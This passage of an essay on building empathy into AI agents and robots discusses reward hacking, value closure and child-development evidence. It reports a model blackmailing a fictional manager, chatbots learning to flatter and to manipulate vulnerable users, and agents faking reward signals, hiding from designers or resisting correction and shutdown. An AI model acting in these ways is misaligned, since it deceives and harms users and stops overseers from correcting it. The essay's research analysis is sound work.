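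Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking and those of the other person in the conversation. The model used the same pair whether the speaker was a user, the AI assistant or a fictional character. Unlike Yoshida and Man's agents, the model apparently doesn't start with its own feelings and extend them to others, although the method could have missed a representation specific to the assistant. These findings don't show that the model feels anything.

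A defender of grounding can reply that the model's concepts depend on the experience of the people who wrote its training text, and are poorer where the text conveys less of that experience. Some evidence supports this. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) discusses a study by Xu and colleagues in which four older language models rated about 4,000 words. The models' ratings matched people's best on qualities such as pleasantness and intensity, less well on links to the senses (including the sense of one's own internal state), and worst on links to bodily movement. Models trained on images as well as text did better on some vision-related ratings, so other kinds of data may fill some of these gaps. Even so, the experience conveyed in text seems to be enough for a great deal of cognitive empathy.

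### Understanding without concern

Sofroniew and colleagues' most worrying example involves an earlier version of the same model. In a fictional test, it played a company's AI system, which a manager called Kyle was about to restrict. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose sharply when it read emails in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep his affair secret because exposure would destroy his marriage. The model then used the affair to threaten him. It had registered how much exposure would hurt Kyle, which made the threat useful.

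In a similar scenario, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Artificially increasing the "desperate" activity raised this to 72%, and increasing "calm" lowered it to zero, although neither change taught the model anything new about Kyle. Warmth towards someone can also be a poor guide to what is good for them. When a user feared that their paintings predicted disasters, the model normally pushed back politely, but with more "loving" activity it encouraged the belief.

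Having suffered doesn't guarantee concern either. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* reports that people with these injuries scored lower than healthy people on questionnaires about taking others' perspectives and feeling concern for them, and links chronic pain to less willingness to help. The injuries change people's lives in many other ways, so pain may not be the whole cause. Still, the finding is some evidence against expecting a robot to become kind because it has been hurt.

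The agent's own needs are therefore one way for it to learn what others need, but they don't by themselves give it a reason to help. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, that reason came from the weight on the partner's drive. A designer could keep such a weight and get the estimate of the partner's welfare from a language model, much as Wang and colleagues rewarded one model according to a simulated user's mood.

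First-hand experience of a need might still help an agent understand those who cannot describe how they feel, such as babies, but even then its use is limited. *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity* describes recordings of 24 babies over several months. The cries differed very little whether parents attributed them to hunger, loneliness or discomfort, and seem to signal how distressed a baby is rather than why. A robot that had once run low on power would therefore still have to check when the baby last ate to judge whether it was hungry.

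## Can the reward be gamed, and does closing values early prevent it?

An agent that reads distress accurately may still find an easier way to raise its score than helping. This is called reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Suppose the girl in the kitchen has cut her finger and is crying. The robot could change the signal by playing music loud enough to drown out her cries. It could change the person by putting a sedative in her milk. It could look away by rolling into the next room, or it could reclassify her, for example by treating her as a source of noise rather than someone who can suffer. Her apparent welfare would improve or stop counting toward the reward, but her finger would still be bleeding.

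The robot can do all of this without ill will, because a learner that repeats whatever raised its reward will repeat these actions once it has come across them. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes warns that if people's signs of happiness and distress are part of the reward, an AI can score higher by forcing or modifying people to show more happiness and less distress. He invites readers to write down any reward function for human well-being and promises to tell them how an AI could exploit it.

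### Feeding the partner or faking the display

Yoshida and Man's agents never cheated in this way, but they had no opportunity to, because the Possessor could not change the Partner's energy display. Suppose we modified their food-sharing world so that the Possessor could set that display to "fed" without penalty and eat in the same step.

Feeding a hungry Partner earned a fed Possessor about 1.18, which was 1.47 for the fall in the Partner's drive minus 0.29 for the risk of going hungry itself. Faking the display produces the same apparent fall in drive without that risk. With w as the weight on the Partner's drive, and ln 19 (about 2.94) as the gap between a hungry drive and a fed one, the two rewards are

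feeding: w × ln 19 − 0.1 × ln 19

faking: w × ln 19

At a weight of w = 0.5, faking earns 1.47 and feeding earns 1.18. The difference of 0.29 is the same at every weight, so a designer cannot remove the incentive to fake by raising the weight. A Possessor with a weight below 0.1 would not feed its partner but would still fake the display.

From this starting point, 1.47 is also the most any behaviour can earn, because rises and falls in drive cancel over time. The real Partner would starve, and the episode would end after ten steps. The Possessor would lose nothing, because it would already have collected the full reward.

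If faking used up the Possessor's turn to eat, it would carry the same risk as feeding and earn the same 1.18 at first. But faking would still earn more in the long run, because a fed Partner gets hungry again after ten steps on average, while a faked display would stay stuck on "fed". Designers could make the display harder to reach or penalise any tampering they detect, though a penalty would also give the agent a reason to hide its tampering.

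### Five ways to stop feeling sorry

People can cheat their own sympathy. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five ways it can fail to respond to someone who is suffering. These correspond fairly closely to parts of the general formula for an empathy reward, and a robot could fail in much the same ways.

| How sympathy fails in people | What goes wrong in the formula | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
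| They don't think about the sufferer | No estimate of her welfare enters the sum | Point its cameras at the floor |
| They notice her but don't see her as a person | She no longer counts among the "others" | Process her crying as background noise |
| They see her as an enemy | The weight on her welfare turns negative | Side with her brother in a fight |
| They see her as unimportant | The weight on her welfare shrinks | Attend to the father and ignore her |
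| They believe she is fine when she isn't | The estimate of her welfare is too high | Take her silence for calm |

These can be honest mistakes, but people also have a motive to make them. Sympathetic people find someone else's suffering unpleasant, and any of the five brings relief. They may therefore talk themselves into thinking that a beggar is faking, or that he brought his troubles on himself. The easiest method is to look away and think about something else.

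Byrnes is more puzzled by people who don't look away than by those who do. He thinks several other drives hold their attention. People enjoy imagining that others would admire their compassion, and anxiety can keep them thinking about a problem against their will. Love probably helps too, as does the fact that people generally like thinking about and being with others. If he is right, human sympathy works as well as it does partly because these other drives make it harder to escape. An agent with only a single term for others' welfare would lack them.

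A written formula offers some protection because designers can fix w at the same positive number for everyone, so the agent cannot turn a person into an enemy or lower her importance. But unless designers also write the rules for recognising people and judging how they are doing, the agent has to learn those rules, and it can learn them badly.

The person whose feelings the agent responds to can also game the reward. Byrnes points out that if he cares about your feelings, you can influence him through the feelings you have or pretend to have. A two-year-old whose scissors have been taken away could learn quite quickly that crying louder gets them back.

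### Leaving the room

An agent can game its reward by looking away if the reward depends on what it sees rather than what it believes. Byrnes uses the example of a large spider. If a brain's reward circuitry penalised only the sight of the spider, closing one's eyes would bring relief while the spider crawled closer. He argues that human brains avoid this by letting learned associations trigger the reward circuitry, so the belief that a spider is nearby is unpleasant too. In the same way, sympathy makes it unpleasant to believe that someone is suffering, even when they are out of sight.

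If a robot's reward depended on its best estimate of the girl's condition, wherever she was, it would gain nothing by rolling into the next room. It could still gain by avoiding evidence that she was unwell, or by learning to interpret that evidence optimistically.

In 1981, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues published a well-known test of whether people help for another person's sake or only to relieve their own distress. As *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* (2021) describes it, female participants watched on a screen as a young woman called Elaine received uncomfortable electric shocks. Elaine was fictional, but the participants didn't know that. Some were told that her values and interests were much like their own, and others were told that hers were very different. The experimenters then said that Elaine was unusually sensitive to the shocks and asked each participant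 to take her place. Half could leave if they refused, while the others would have to keep watching.

The experiment had 44 participants, 11 in each condition. The table gives the share who agreed to take the shocks.

| | Had to stay and watch | Could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed similar | 82% | 91% |
| Elaine seemed different | 64% | 18% |

People who help only to relieve their own distress should help less when they can leave instead. Participants did so when Elaine seemed different from them, but not when she seemed similar.

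In a second experiment, 48 women took a dummy pill before watching Elaine. Some heard that it would make them uneasy, so they could blame their unease on the pill and see the rest of their reaction as concern for her. Others heard that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, so they could attribute those feelings to the pill and see their reaction to Elaine as unease. When they could leave easily, 83% of the first group helped, compared with 33% of the second.

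The groups were small, and in the first experiment the low figure of 18% was two women out of 11. Anyone who left would stop seeing the shocks but still know that Elaine was getting them, so some of those who stayed may have expected to feel guilty later if they left. Others may have wanted the experimenter to think well of them. The results are therefore good evidence against one selfish motive, the wish to stop watching, but weaker evidence against other selfish motives.

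The design would work well for robots. A tester could train a robot with an empathy reward, then put it near someone in distress, with the door open in some trials and shut in others. If the robot helps only when the door is shut, the reward has taught it to end its own exposure to the distress. Most of the simulated agents that learned to help had no way out, so their helping does not show whether they learned the same thing.

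### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Language models already get rewards based on how users seem to feel, and at least one learned to please them in ways its designers did not want. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They then used its predictions as part of the reward for a 70-billion-parameter language model. The rest of the reward came from helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3).

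In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised the number of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The replies became more positive and bubbly, but their scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The model also started repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation.

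When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot to win hearts from users, it learned to win them in a case where a heart was a poor measure of how good the reply was. They penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which slowed such changes but did not prevent this one. Hearts had seemed a sensible thing to reward because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. The predicted number of hearts had also tracked the actual change closely across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95, but the researchers had not trained those versions to win hearts.

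Other ways of pleasing users are more harmful than a goodbye and harder to count. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users whose approval they could win that way. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. The average score for users' welfare could therefore be high even if a few people were seriously harmed.

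This behaviour has sources other than approval. *Position* (2026), which supports optimising language models for users' well-being, argues that preference labels that reward affirmation teach models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the common version of that explanation on three families of open models, using three measures of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Before any training on people's preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have afterwards. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

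There is still no settled way to measure sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting how often a model changes its answer under pressure mixes up how strongly the user's claim pushes the model with how firmly it held its original answer. Still, Yang and colleagues' three measures roughly agree. A reward for approval can teach a model to please, as the hearts did, but removing the reward would not necessarily make the model honest.

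### Approval from a caregiver

Supporters of staged development might reply that a father who knows his daughter would teach the robot better than strangers tapping hearts. He can look at her cut finger instead of judging by the noise, so he would notice if the robot were drowning out her cries. This is a real advantage, but under caregiver scaffolding he gradually stops checking. And if the robot learns from his approval, it can learn to game that approval.

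In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes examines this problem by imagining an AI that wants the approval of a person called Hugh. Even if designers choose Hugh for his honesty and good judgement, whenever he approves of the AI, it has done something that made him express approval, but it may not have behaved honestly. The AI is therefore likely to learn to make a good impression on Hugh, and it might lie, cheat and steal to do so.

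Changing when the approval arrives doesn't solve this. According to Byrnes, an AI that wants immediate approval becomes sycophantic, and one that wants people's eventual approval has a reason to brainwash them. Teaching the AI to take pride in being helpful might not be enough either, since most people don't find it helpful when someone keeps pressing an unwelcome point. A robot that took pride in being helpful might drop its warning about the scissors as soon as the father got annoyed.

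Evidence from language models suggests that the choice of caregiver and the instructions both matter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured whether people prefer replies that agree with the user. They did, but only slightly, and often where agreement was appropriate. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the results depended on who was judging. Users voting on an open website favored the more agreeable of two replies by a margin of 23.4 percentage points, while annotators recruited across five countries for a study of diverse values favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

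Bhattacharjee and colleagues also replaced human judges with a language model that graded replies for values such as empathy and supportiveness. A small model trained on these grades agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained to play down the same values. This effect is modest, particularly as the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, and values picked at random moved the results in both directions. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. This matters for a robot that has spent years with one family, because it has a lot of information about what its members like to hear.

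A caregiver can therefore supply better feedback than a crowd, but staging by itself doesn't stop an agent from gaming that feedback. Value closure gives supporters of staged development a stronger answer. If the robot cares about the girl by the end of its upbringing, its designers could lock in its values then, before it discovers how to cheat.

### Freezing what an agent wants

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* contains the most careful argument about this idea. Byrnes imagines a future AI that works somewhat like a human brain, with two kinds of learning. Through one, it learns facts, such as that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other changes its desires, as when a person tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

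The learning rule in the tofu example, which moves an estimate part of the way towards each new reward, describes the second kind. Value closure sets that rule's learning rate, α, to zero but lets the agent keep learning facts.

Continued learning moves desires towards whatever the reward function rewards, including its mistakes. Suppose a Possessor has learned to value feeding its partner at 1.18 and, having never faked a display, values faking at 0. If it occasionally fakes the display by accident, with a learning rate of α = 0.1, its estimate for faking rises towards 1.47. The estimate passes 1.18 on the sixteenth accident, and from then on the agent prefers to fake. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting, because the reward has shaped the agent's desires to match the reward's flaws too closely.

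If the designers had set α to zero before the first accident, the estimate for faking would have stayed at 0 and the Possessor would have kept feeding its partner. This is why closing values early is attractive. Closure is also separate from the length of an upbringing, because a designer could close values after an afternoon's training or after ten years.

Closing an agent's values early doesn't require an upbringing. Byrnes once proposed finding the concept of human flourishing inside a trained AI, marking it directly as very desirable, and altering the learning process so that this desire could never fade and no other desire could seriously compete with it. He called this a plan for "mediocre alignment", had little confidence in it, and has since grown more pessimistic about it.

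An agent might also close its own values. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted, so his reward circuitry has never made him want cigarettes. An AI could likewise avoid situations that would change its desires, or break into its own code and lower its learning rate. Byrnes expects that agents that care about the distant future will usually do this. Someone in a long campaign for nuclear disarmament, for example, would refuse a drug that made them blissfully content with the world as it is, because the campaign would then fail. He doesn't think it's inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their desires as they get older.

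The avoidance that preserves a kind agent's values will also preserve a cruel agent's, and a clever agent may hide from its designers the situations in which they could correct it. For example, freezing the Possessor after its sixteenth accident would preserve its preference for faking.

Closing values early also makes the outcome depend on which desires formed first, which may depend on the training environment or even on the random numbers used to start the network. If learning continues for long enough, designers can at least inspect the reward function and think about what would maximise it. Supporters of staged development want the order of experience to matter, but they have to choose an order without being able to predict its effects very well. Byrnes regards this dependence on order as the minor problem with under-sculpting, his term for stopping changes to the agent's values too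 soon.

### Old concepts in new situations

He thinks the major problem is that the agent's concepts will keep changing after its desires have stopped. Suppose the household robot learns from scissors and hot pans to want to keep the girl from harm, and its designers then freeze that desire. At nine she wants to climb a tree, and at fifteen she wants to spend an evening with friends her father dislikes. The robot can learn every relevant fact about trees and teenagers without learning whether either case involves the kind of harm it should prevent.

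A person facing an unfamiliar situation can think about it from different angles and notice which options feel right. Byrnes believes that people consult their innate social drives when they do this. For them, "flourishing" largely means "good", so it seems to extend easily to any new situation. An AI with a frozen desire for flourishing would have only its learned associations with the word. In a strange enough future, some of those associations would count for an action and others against it. The AI might then choose almost at random, do nothing, or build new concepts that it had no feelings about.

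One reader objected that Claude models can already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they picked up from text and later training. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection in a footnote, where he answers that online text is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so strange scenarios are less new to a language model than they look. A scenario as unfamiliar as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian might be much harder. Neither side has a test that would settle this, because anything the testers can describe may already resemble the training text.

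Letting the robot keep learning facts also creates a simpler problem. Suppose that when its designers freeze its values, the robot actually wants the girl's face to look calm. It has never used a sedative, so nothing seems wrong. Later it reads a leaflet about sedatives and learns that sedating her is a better way to satisfy the same desire. Value closure stops an agent from learning to want the signal, but it doesn't help if the agent already wanted the signal when its values were frozen.

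### Why stopping early may be too late

In ordinary machine learning, engineers often stop training early because a network tends to learn the broad pattern in its data before the random noise. By analogy, an agent might learn to want what its designers intended before it learns to exploit flaws in the reward. If so, designers would only have to stop at the right moment.

Byrnes doubts that the analogy holds, since the intended desire may be no simpler than the unintended one. An agent has to keep track of what a person believes whether it wants to avoid misleading them or only to avoid getting caught. He expects the desire to avoid getting caught to come first, just as he expects an agent to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. If so, there is no good early stage to preserve, and freezing the agent's values at any point would fix the wrong desire in place.

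The sycophancy results fit his worry, although they measure behaviour and are only weak evidence about desires. On the test of social sycophancy, Yang and colleagues' models scored between 41% and 53% after pretraining, and between about 75% and 84% after instruction tuning turned them into assistants. Later training changed those scores by no more than a few points. If developers had closed the models' values after instruction tuning, to protect them from people's preferences, they would have preserved nearly all the sycophancy.

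The values of today's language models might also be hard to close in this way. Byrnes says the line between desires and behaviour will be clear in a brain-like AI, where separate parts handle each, but is fuzzy and disputed in language models trained on human feedback. Freezing only such a model's desires would require finding them first, and freezing the whole model would also stop it from learning facts and skills.

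### Learning only when someone is there

He proposes stopping only some of the learning rather than all of it, and he thinks human compassion already works a little like this. In his example, a powerful being called Omega offers him a series of deals. On the first day, he presses a button that puts an annoying speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV. The deals get worse each day, and by the tenth, the button would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out.

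Byrnes compares this with an AI that gets a penalty only when someone catches it breaking a rule. The AI breaks a small rule unnoticed and benefits, then does so again, and learns that breaking rules without getting caught is good. It has no reason to stop at the tenth deal, but Byrnes does, because he finds the thought of the dying aliens unpleasant in itself.

He has never met an alien, so he needs to explain why that unpleasantness doesn't fade, as an unrewarded habit would. His proposal is a learned detector of people. Innate circuits respond to crude signs that a person is present, such as a face, a voice or a touch. While they respond, the detector learns from what is happening. When they don't, its learning rate drops to zero, but it keeps running and can still respond to the mere thought of someone suffering. In the notation of the learning rule,

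α = 0.1 if a person is present, and 0 if not

where 0.1 is an invented value. Suppose a robot rates the girl's pain at −0.5 and then has twenty thoughts about her pain while she is at nursery, none of which brings any reward or penalty. With ordinary learning, its rating would shrink to about −0.06. With the detector, it would stay at −0.5, and the robot would go on learning about her whenever she was at home.

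This is a better idea than a permanent freeze, because the people the agent cares about can still correct its concern. A robot could probably have such a detector today, as software that recognises faces and speech is common. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes would tune the detector to people and leave out animals. The robot's concern would then be less general, since animals would benefit only as far as people wanted them to.

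But the detector mainly protects the robot's concern from being changed by what the robot learns when no one is present. If the robot gives the girl a sedative, she is present and learning is switched on, so the robot would learn from her calm face that sedatives work. It might also learn the wrong lesson from a doll or a face on television.

The same reader raised a historical objection. For centuries people lived alongside slaves, saw them suffer every day, and mostly felt no need to object. Being near people who suffer evidently doesn't guarantee that people learn compassion. The reader gives more credit to culture and explicit moral reasoning, which extended concern to people whom earlier generations had ignored. Byrnes's list of ways that sympathy fails could explain the slave owners' indifference, but then the detector alone wouldn't be enough to overcome those failures.

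In his 2026 notes, Byrnes corrects part of his earlier argument, writing that he had linked under-sculpting too closely with kindness. Pausing changes to an agent's reactions tends by itself to produce phobias and risk aversion. Someone terrified of spiders may stay terrified after thousands of encounters with harmless ones, because the fear reinforces itself. Byrnes now thinks the aliens are protected because his reward depends on the right thing, which is whether he believes they are happy. On this view, closing values can preserve concern for others only if the agent already has it.

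### Two dilemmas

In the same notes, Byrnes describes two dilemmas he has been unable to resolve. One, which he calls "the visceral reaction updating dilemma", arises when a system trains an agent's gut reactions by continually labelling things as good or bad, honest or dishonest. If the agent keeps learning from the labels, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps involving new technology, where they no longer match what its designers meant. If it stops learning from them, the world and its own understanding will change until its old reactions no longer mean what they once did.

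"The value drift dilemma" argues that unless designers lock in some values, such as that torture is bad, they can't predict what the agent will want after radical changes in technology and knowledge. But locking them in rules out moral progress and makes the agent brittle when those changes come. A household robot built in 1950 with the values of a respectable family of the time might have been very reliable, but few families would want it now.

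Byrnes finds both branches of each dilemma intuitively unacceptable. He used to alternate between plans, rejecting one because of the first branch and its replacement because of the second. Then he noticed that people would face the same choices if AI were impossible. If he has to choose, he leans towards leaving values open in both cases, as human societies do, and trusting a foresighted AI to protect the values that matter to it.

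That concession is significant for the debate about staged development, since he had earlier seen real promise in pausing desires. But it answers less than it seems to, because an AI that deliberately protects its values is closing them itself, and it will protect whatever values it has.

He also suggests putting off some of the difficulty by having an AI work out what is true and explain it to people, without acting on its conclusions. Such an AI would meet fewer new situations before people could consider its advice. It would still meet some, because hard thinking about philosophy can upset old concepts even without new technology.

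### Correcting an agent whose values are closed

The people who live with a closed agent suffer much of the harm from any mistake in its values. The father's disapproval can change the robot's desires only while they are open. After they close, the robot can still learn that he dislikes being interrupted at dinner and use that knowledge to get what it already wanted, but he can no longer teach it to want something else.

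How much this matters depends on which desires the designers froze. If the robot wants to keep scissors away from the girl, nobody can persuade it to help her use them for art homework when she is ten. If it instead wants to keep her safe, it can learn that ten-year-olds manage scissors well enough. Broader desires therefore need less correction, but they leave more room for odd interpretations in unfamiliar cases.

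Designers could try to include a desire to accept correction among the values they close. Byrnes worries that this concept will also extend badly to new situations. His example is an AI deciding whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith, which might be helpful in some senses and an imposition in others. A robot that had learned to accept correction from a father would face a similar problem if the parents divorced and gave it opposite instructions.

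Like the disarmament campaigner who refuses the drug, the agent may also resist having its values reopened, because a correction would make it worse at achieving what it now cares about. An agent with open values could resist too, but its designers would have a working way to change its values if it let them.

If designers kept a copy saved before the closure, they could switch off the faulty robot, return to the copy and repeat the rest of the upbringing with better lessons. If they had already sold thousands of robots with the same closed values, they would have to replace them all. The plan also works only if the robots allow people to switch them off.

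## What human development shows

Researchers cannot repeat a child's upbringing with different lessons, so what they know about how people come to care for one another comes from filming babies, comparing twins and following children whose early lives differed greatly. Supporters of staged development point to the order in which children's empathy seems to appear, and to what parents do. Supporters of simple drives point out that most children turn out reasonably kind even though no two families raise them alike. Supporters of a fixed reward rely least on evidence from childhood, but they can cite evidence that rewards teach even adults to care.

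### Hoffman's stages

Asada's path for robots, from contagion to sympathy, resembles a theory that the psychologist Martin Hoffman developed from the 1970s onwards. As Davidov, Paz and colleagues explain in *Caring babies* (2020), Hoffman thought that babies in their first year only catch other people's distress. Newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry than when they hear other unpleasant sounds that are equally loud. Hoffman's theory is that they mistake the other baby's distress for their own.

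Concern for the other person comes towards the middle of the second year, when children start to recognise themselves in a mirror. Researchers test for this by secretly putting a red mark on a child's nose and watching whether she touches her own nose when she sees her reflection. In Hoffman's later stages, children learn that other people's feelings can differ from theirs, and eventually they respond to someone's overall life circumstances, such as poverty.

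There is good reason to expect this order. *The emergence of human prosociality* points out that someone who takes another's distress for her own will try to end her own distress, for instance by leaving. Batson's experiments tested for this selfish motive. In 1992, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and colleagues found that toddlers' concern and helping were linked to recognising themselves in the mirror. Reviews such as *Rethinking empathy development in childhood and adolescence* still describe empathy as a series of stages that build on one another.

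But most studies began with children in their second year, because researchers expected concern to emerge then, and so could hardly have detected it earlier.

### Concern before the mirror

Zahn-Waxler later helped challenge the theory her own study had supported. In *Concern for others in the first year of life* (2013), she, Davidov and two colleagues argued that babies can feel concern without any idea of themselves as people. They only need a basic sense that the crying is coming from somewhere else, which they seem to have very early. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* describes experiments in which infants could tell recordings of their own cries from those of another infant, which is a problem for Hoffman's explanation of contagious crying.

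The first evidence came from small samples. Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler found modest signs of empathy before the first birthday in *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months*, but they studied only 37 infants. Davidov and colleagues then followed 165 Israeli infants, visiting them at home at 3, 6, 12 and 18 months. At each visit, the experimenter pretended to have hurt her knee and cried for a minute, the mother pretended to have hit her finger with a toy, and the baby watched a video of another baby crying. Coders rated the baby's concern from 0 to 3, based mainly on facial expression but also on voice and posture. They separately rated the baby's efforts to work out what was wrong, the baby's own distress and any attempts to help.

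Some babies showed concern at three months, more than a year before most children recognise themselves in a mirror. Concern then grew gradually and levelled off in the second year, while helping and comforting increased rapidly that year. Babies who had shown more empathy at three and six months tried harder to help at 18 months.

A three-month-old's frown is hard to interpret. In *When do children begin to care for others?*, Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024) object that the coders could count a slight furrowing of the brow as concern, though it might just as well show surprise. Davidov and colleagues had compared the crying with calm scenes, such as a mother reading aloud, which are neither surprising nor emotional. Paulus and colleagues therefore added an experimenter who laughed. They tested 127 infants at 6, 10, 14 and 18 months. In the first year, the infants reacted to laughter and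 pain in much the same way, and clear differences appeared only in the second. At six months, the infants who scored higher for concern also tended to be more distressed themselves, which looks more like contagion than concern.

Even emotional contagion is uncertain. Paulus and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds showed the same balance of happy and sad expressions when watching videos of crying babies as when watching a video with white noise. *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* warns that some children who seem concerned may only be reacting to an unpleasant sound. It also notes that concern is linked to self-recognition when mothers answer a questionnaire about their child, but not in two studies that used recognition tasks. Paulus and colleagues have since found such a link in the second year of life.

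The laughing experimenter was a better control, so the case for true concern in the first months is weaker than it seemed in 2020. Still, surprise alone doesn't easily explain why early reactions predicted later helping. A baby who watches people closely might score well on both measures, or the early reactions might be the beginnings of concern. Both teams agree that concern develops gradually, which fits poorly with a theory of distinct stages. *Early empathy development* also points out that most of the research comes from industrialised Western samples, so it is unclear how far any of this applies elsewhere.

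### What is left of the order

Children show concern before they can help effectively. A baby can look worried about her mother's hurt finger long before she can fetch a plaster. Robot designers can still borrow this part of the sequence with some confidence, but the delay may come mostly from weak muscles and not knowing what to do, and a robot need not have either problem.

Asada's model relies more on the claim that the ability to tell oneself apart from others grows out of a stage of merged rhythms. If newborns can already make a basic version of this distinction, children may never go through such a stage. A robot doesn't need to go through one either. Yoshida and Man's agents had this distinction built in from their first training step, because they received their own energy and their partner's as separate inputs.

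Asada's idea that sympathy depends on restraining a shared emotion holds up better. Davidov and colleagues also think that babies show concern when they can control their own arousal, and distress when they can't. But they expect this to vary from moment to moment, as it does in adults.

Even if the stages of empathy always appeared in the same order in children, that wouldn't show that the early stages produce the later ones. Children get baby teeth before they learn to read, but teething doesn't teach them to read. To show that emotional contagion is a necessary step towards sympathy, researchers would have to remove it and see whether sympathy still developed, which they could do with simulated agents but not with children.

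### What twins show about families

Supporters of staged development could give up the fixed order and still argue that a good caregiver makes a child kinder. Twin studies are the usual way to test this. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. Suppose that A is the share of the differences between children that comes from genes, and C is the share that comes from the environment that twins have in common, such as their parents' general approach. In the simplest model, the correlations between twins are

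identical twins: A + C

fraternal twins: A/2 + C

Doubling the difference between the two correlations therefore gives A, and subtracting A from the identical twins' correlation gives C. The remainder, E, comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error.

*Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood* (Knafo and Plomin, 2006) used parents' ratings of 9,424 twin pairs at ages 2, 3, 4 and 7. The table gives the study's averages for ages 2 and 7, with the last column calculated as the remainder.

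| Age | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

In the simple model, these shares would mean that the correlation between fraternal twins' scores fell from about 0.63 at age two to 0.34 at age seven, while the correlation for identical twins fell less, from 0.79 to 0.64. On these figures, the family environment that children share accounts for nearly half of the differences in kindness at age two and almost none at age seven.

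Some of the drop could come from the ratings. A parent who thinks well of both twins will give them similar scores, which looks like an effect of shared environment. Teachers' ratings at age seven largely agreed with the parents', but there were none at age two. Direct observation provides some evidence that the drop isn't only due to the ratings. *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* (Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues, 2008) observed how 409 twin pairs responded to simulated pain between 14 and 36 months of age, and also found that genetic effects rose with age while shared environmental effects fell.

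The pattern also appears outside the West. In Hur and Rushton's *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* (2007), mothers rated the prosocial behaviour of 514 pairs of South Korean twins aged two to nine. The best model attributed 55% of the differences to genes, 45% to experiences the twins didn't share, and nothing to shared environment. But the method of measurement matters. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* mentions an experiment in which seven- to nine-year-olds could compensate someone who had been treated unfairly. The experiment found no significant effect of genes or shared environment.

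A small C also doesn't mean that parents have no influence. If a father is gentler with one twin than with the other, the effect counts towards E. Researchers can study such cases in identical twins, because genes can't explain the differences between them. According to the *Annual Research Review* on early conduct problems, the twin who received harsher or less warm parenting tended to have more callous-unemotional traits, meaning low empathy, little guilt and shallow feelings for others. The influence may run partly the other way, since a colder child may be harder to treat warmly.

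Callous-unemotional traits show how poorly kindness might develop in an ordinary home. Takahashi, Pease and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits*, studied 8,958 twin pairs from age 7 to 16. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the differences in the children's starting levels of these traits but only 43.6% of the differences in how those levels changed. Experience therefore seems to have influenced the changes more than the starting levels.

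### Praise and inherited risk

Adoption separates genes from upbringing more cleanly, because adoptive parents did not pass their genes to the child. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* summarises research on 561 children in the United States, most of whom joined their adoptive families within days of birth.

In one adoption study, researchers asked the biological mothers about serious antisocial behaviour, such as breaking the law. When the children were 18 months old, the researchers visited the adoptive homes, filmed three minutes of tidying up toys, and counted how often the adoptive mother said things like "good job". At 27 months, children whose biological mothers had behaved more antisocially showed more callous-unemotional behaviour, even though those mothers had not raised them. Children whose adoptive mothers had praised them more showed less of it. Both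 effects were small. A difference of one standard deviation in the mother's behaviour went with a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation in the child's.

The inherited risk showed clearly when adoptive mothers gave little praise (a standardised effect of 0.24) but almost disappeared when they gave a lot (0.01). A companion study by Waller, Trentacosta and colleagues, *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour*, looked at fearlessness instead. Fearless biological mothers tended to have fearless children, who went on to show more callous-unemotional behaviour. Very positive adoptive parenting reduced that risk too.

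The evidence has weaknesses. The adoptive mothers themselves reported how callous their children were, and a mother who praises a lot may also judge her child generously. The families were richer than average, and 27 months is very young. But if the finding is right, a caregiver matters most to a learner whose inborn concern for others is weak. That would give designers a reason to add caregiver scaffolding when they aren't sure they have written the drives correctly. The finding doesn't show that praise can replace a missing drive, because even the highest-risk children probably had some human social drives for the praise to work on.

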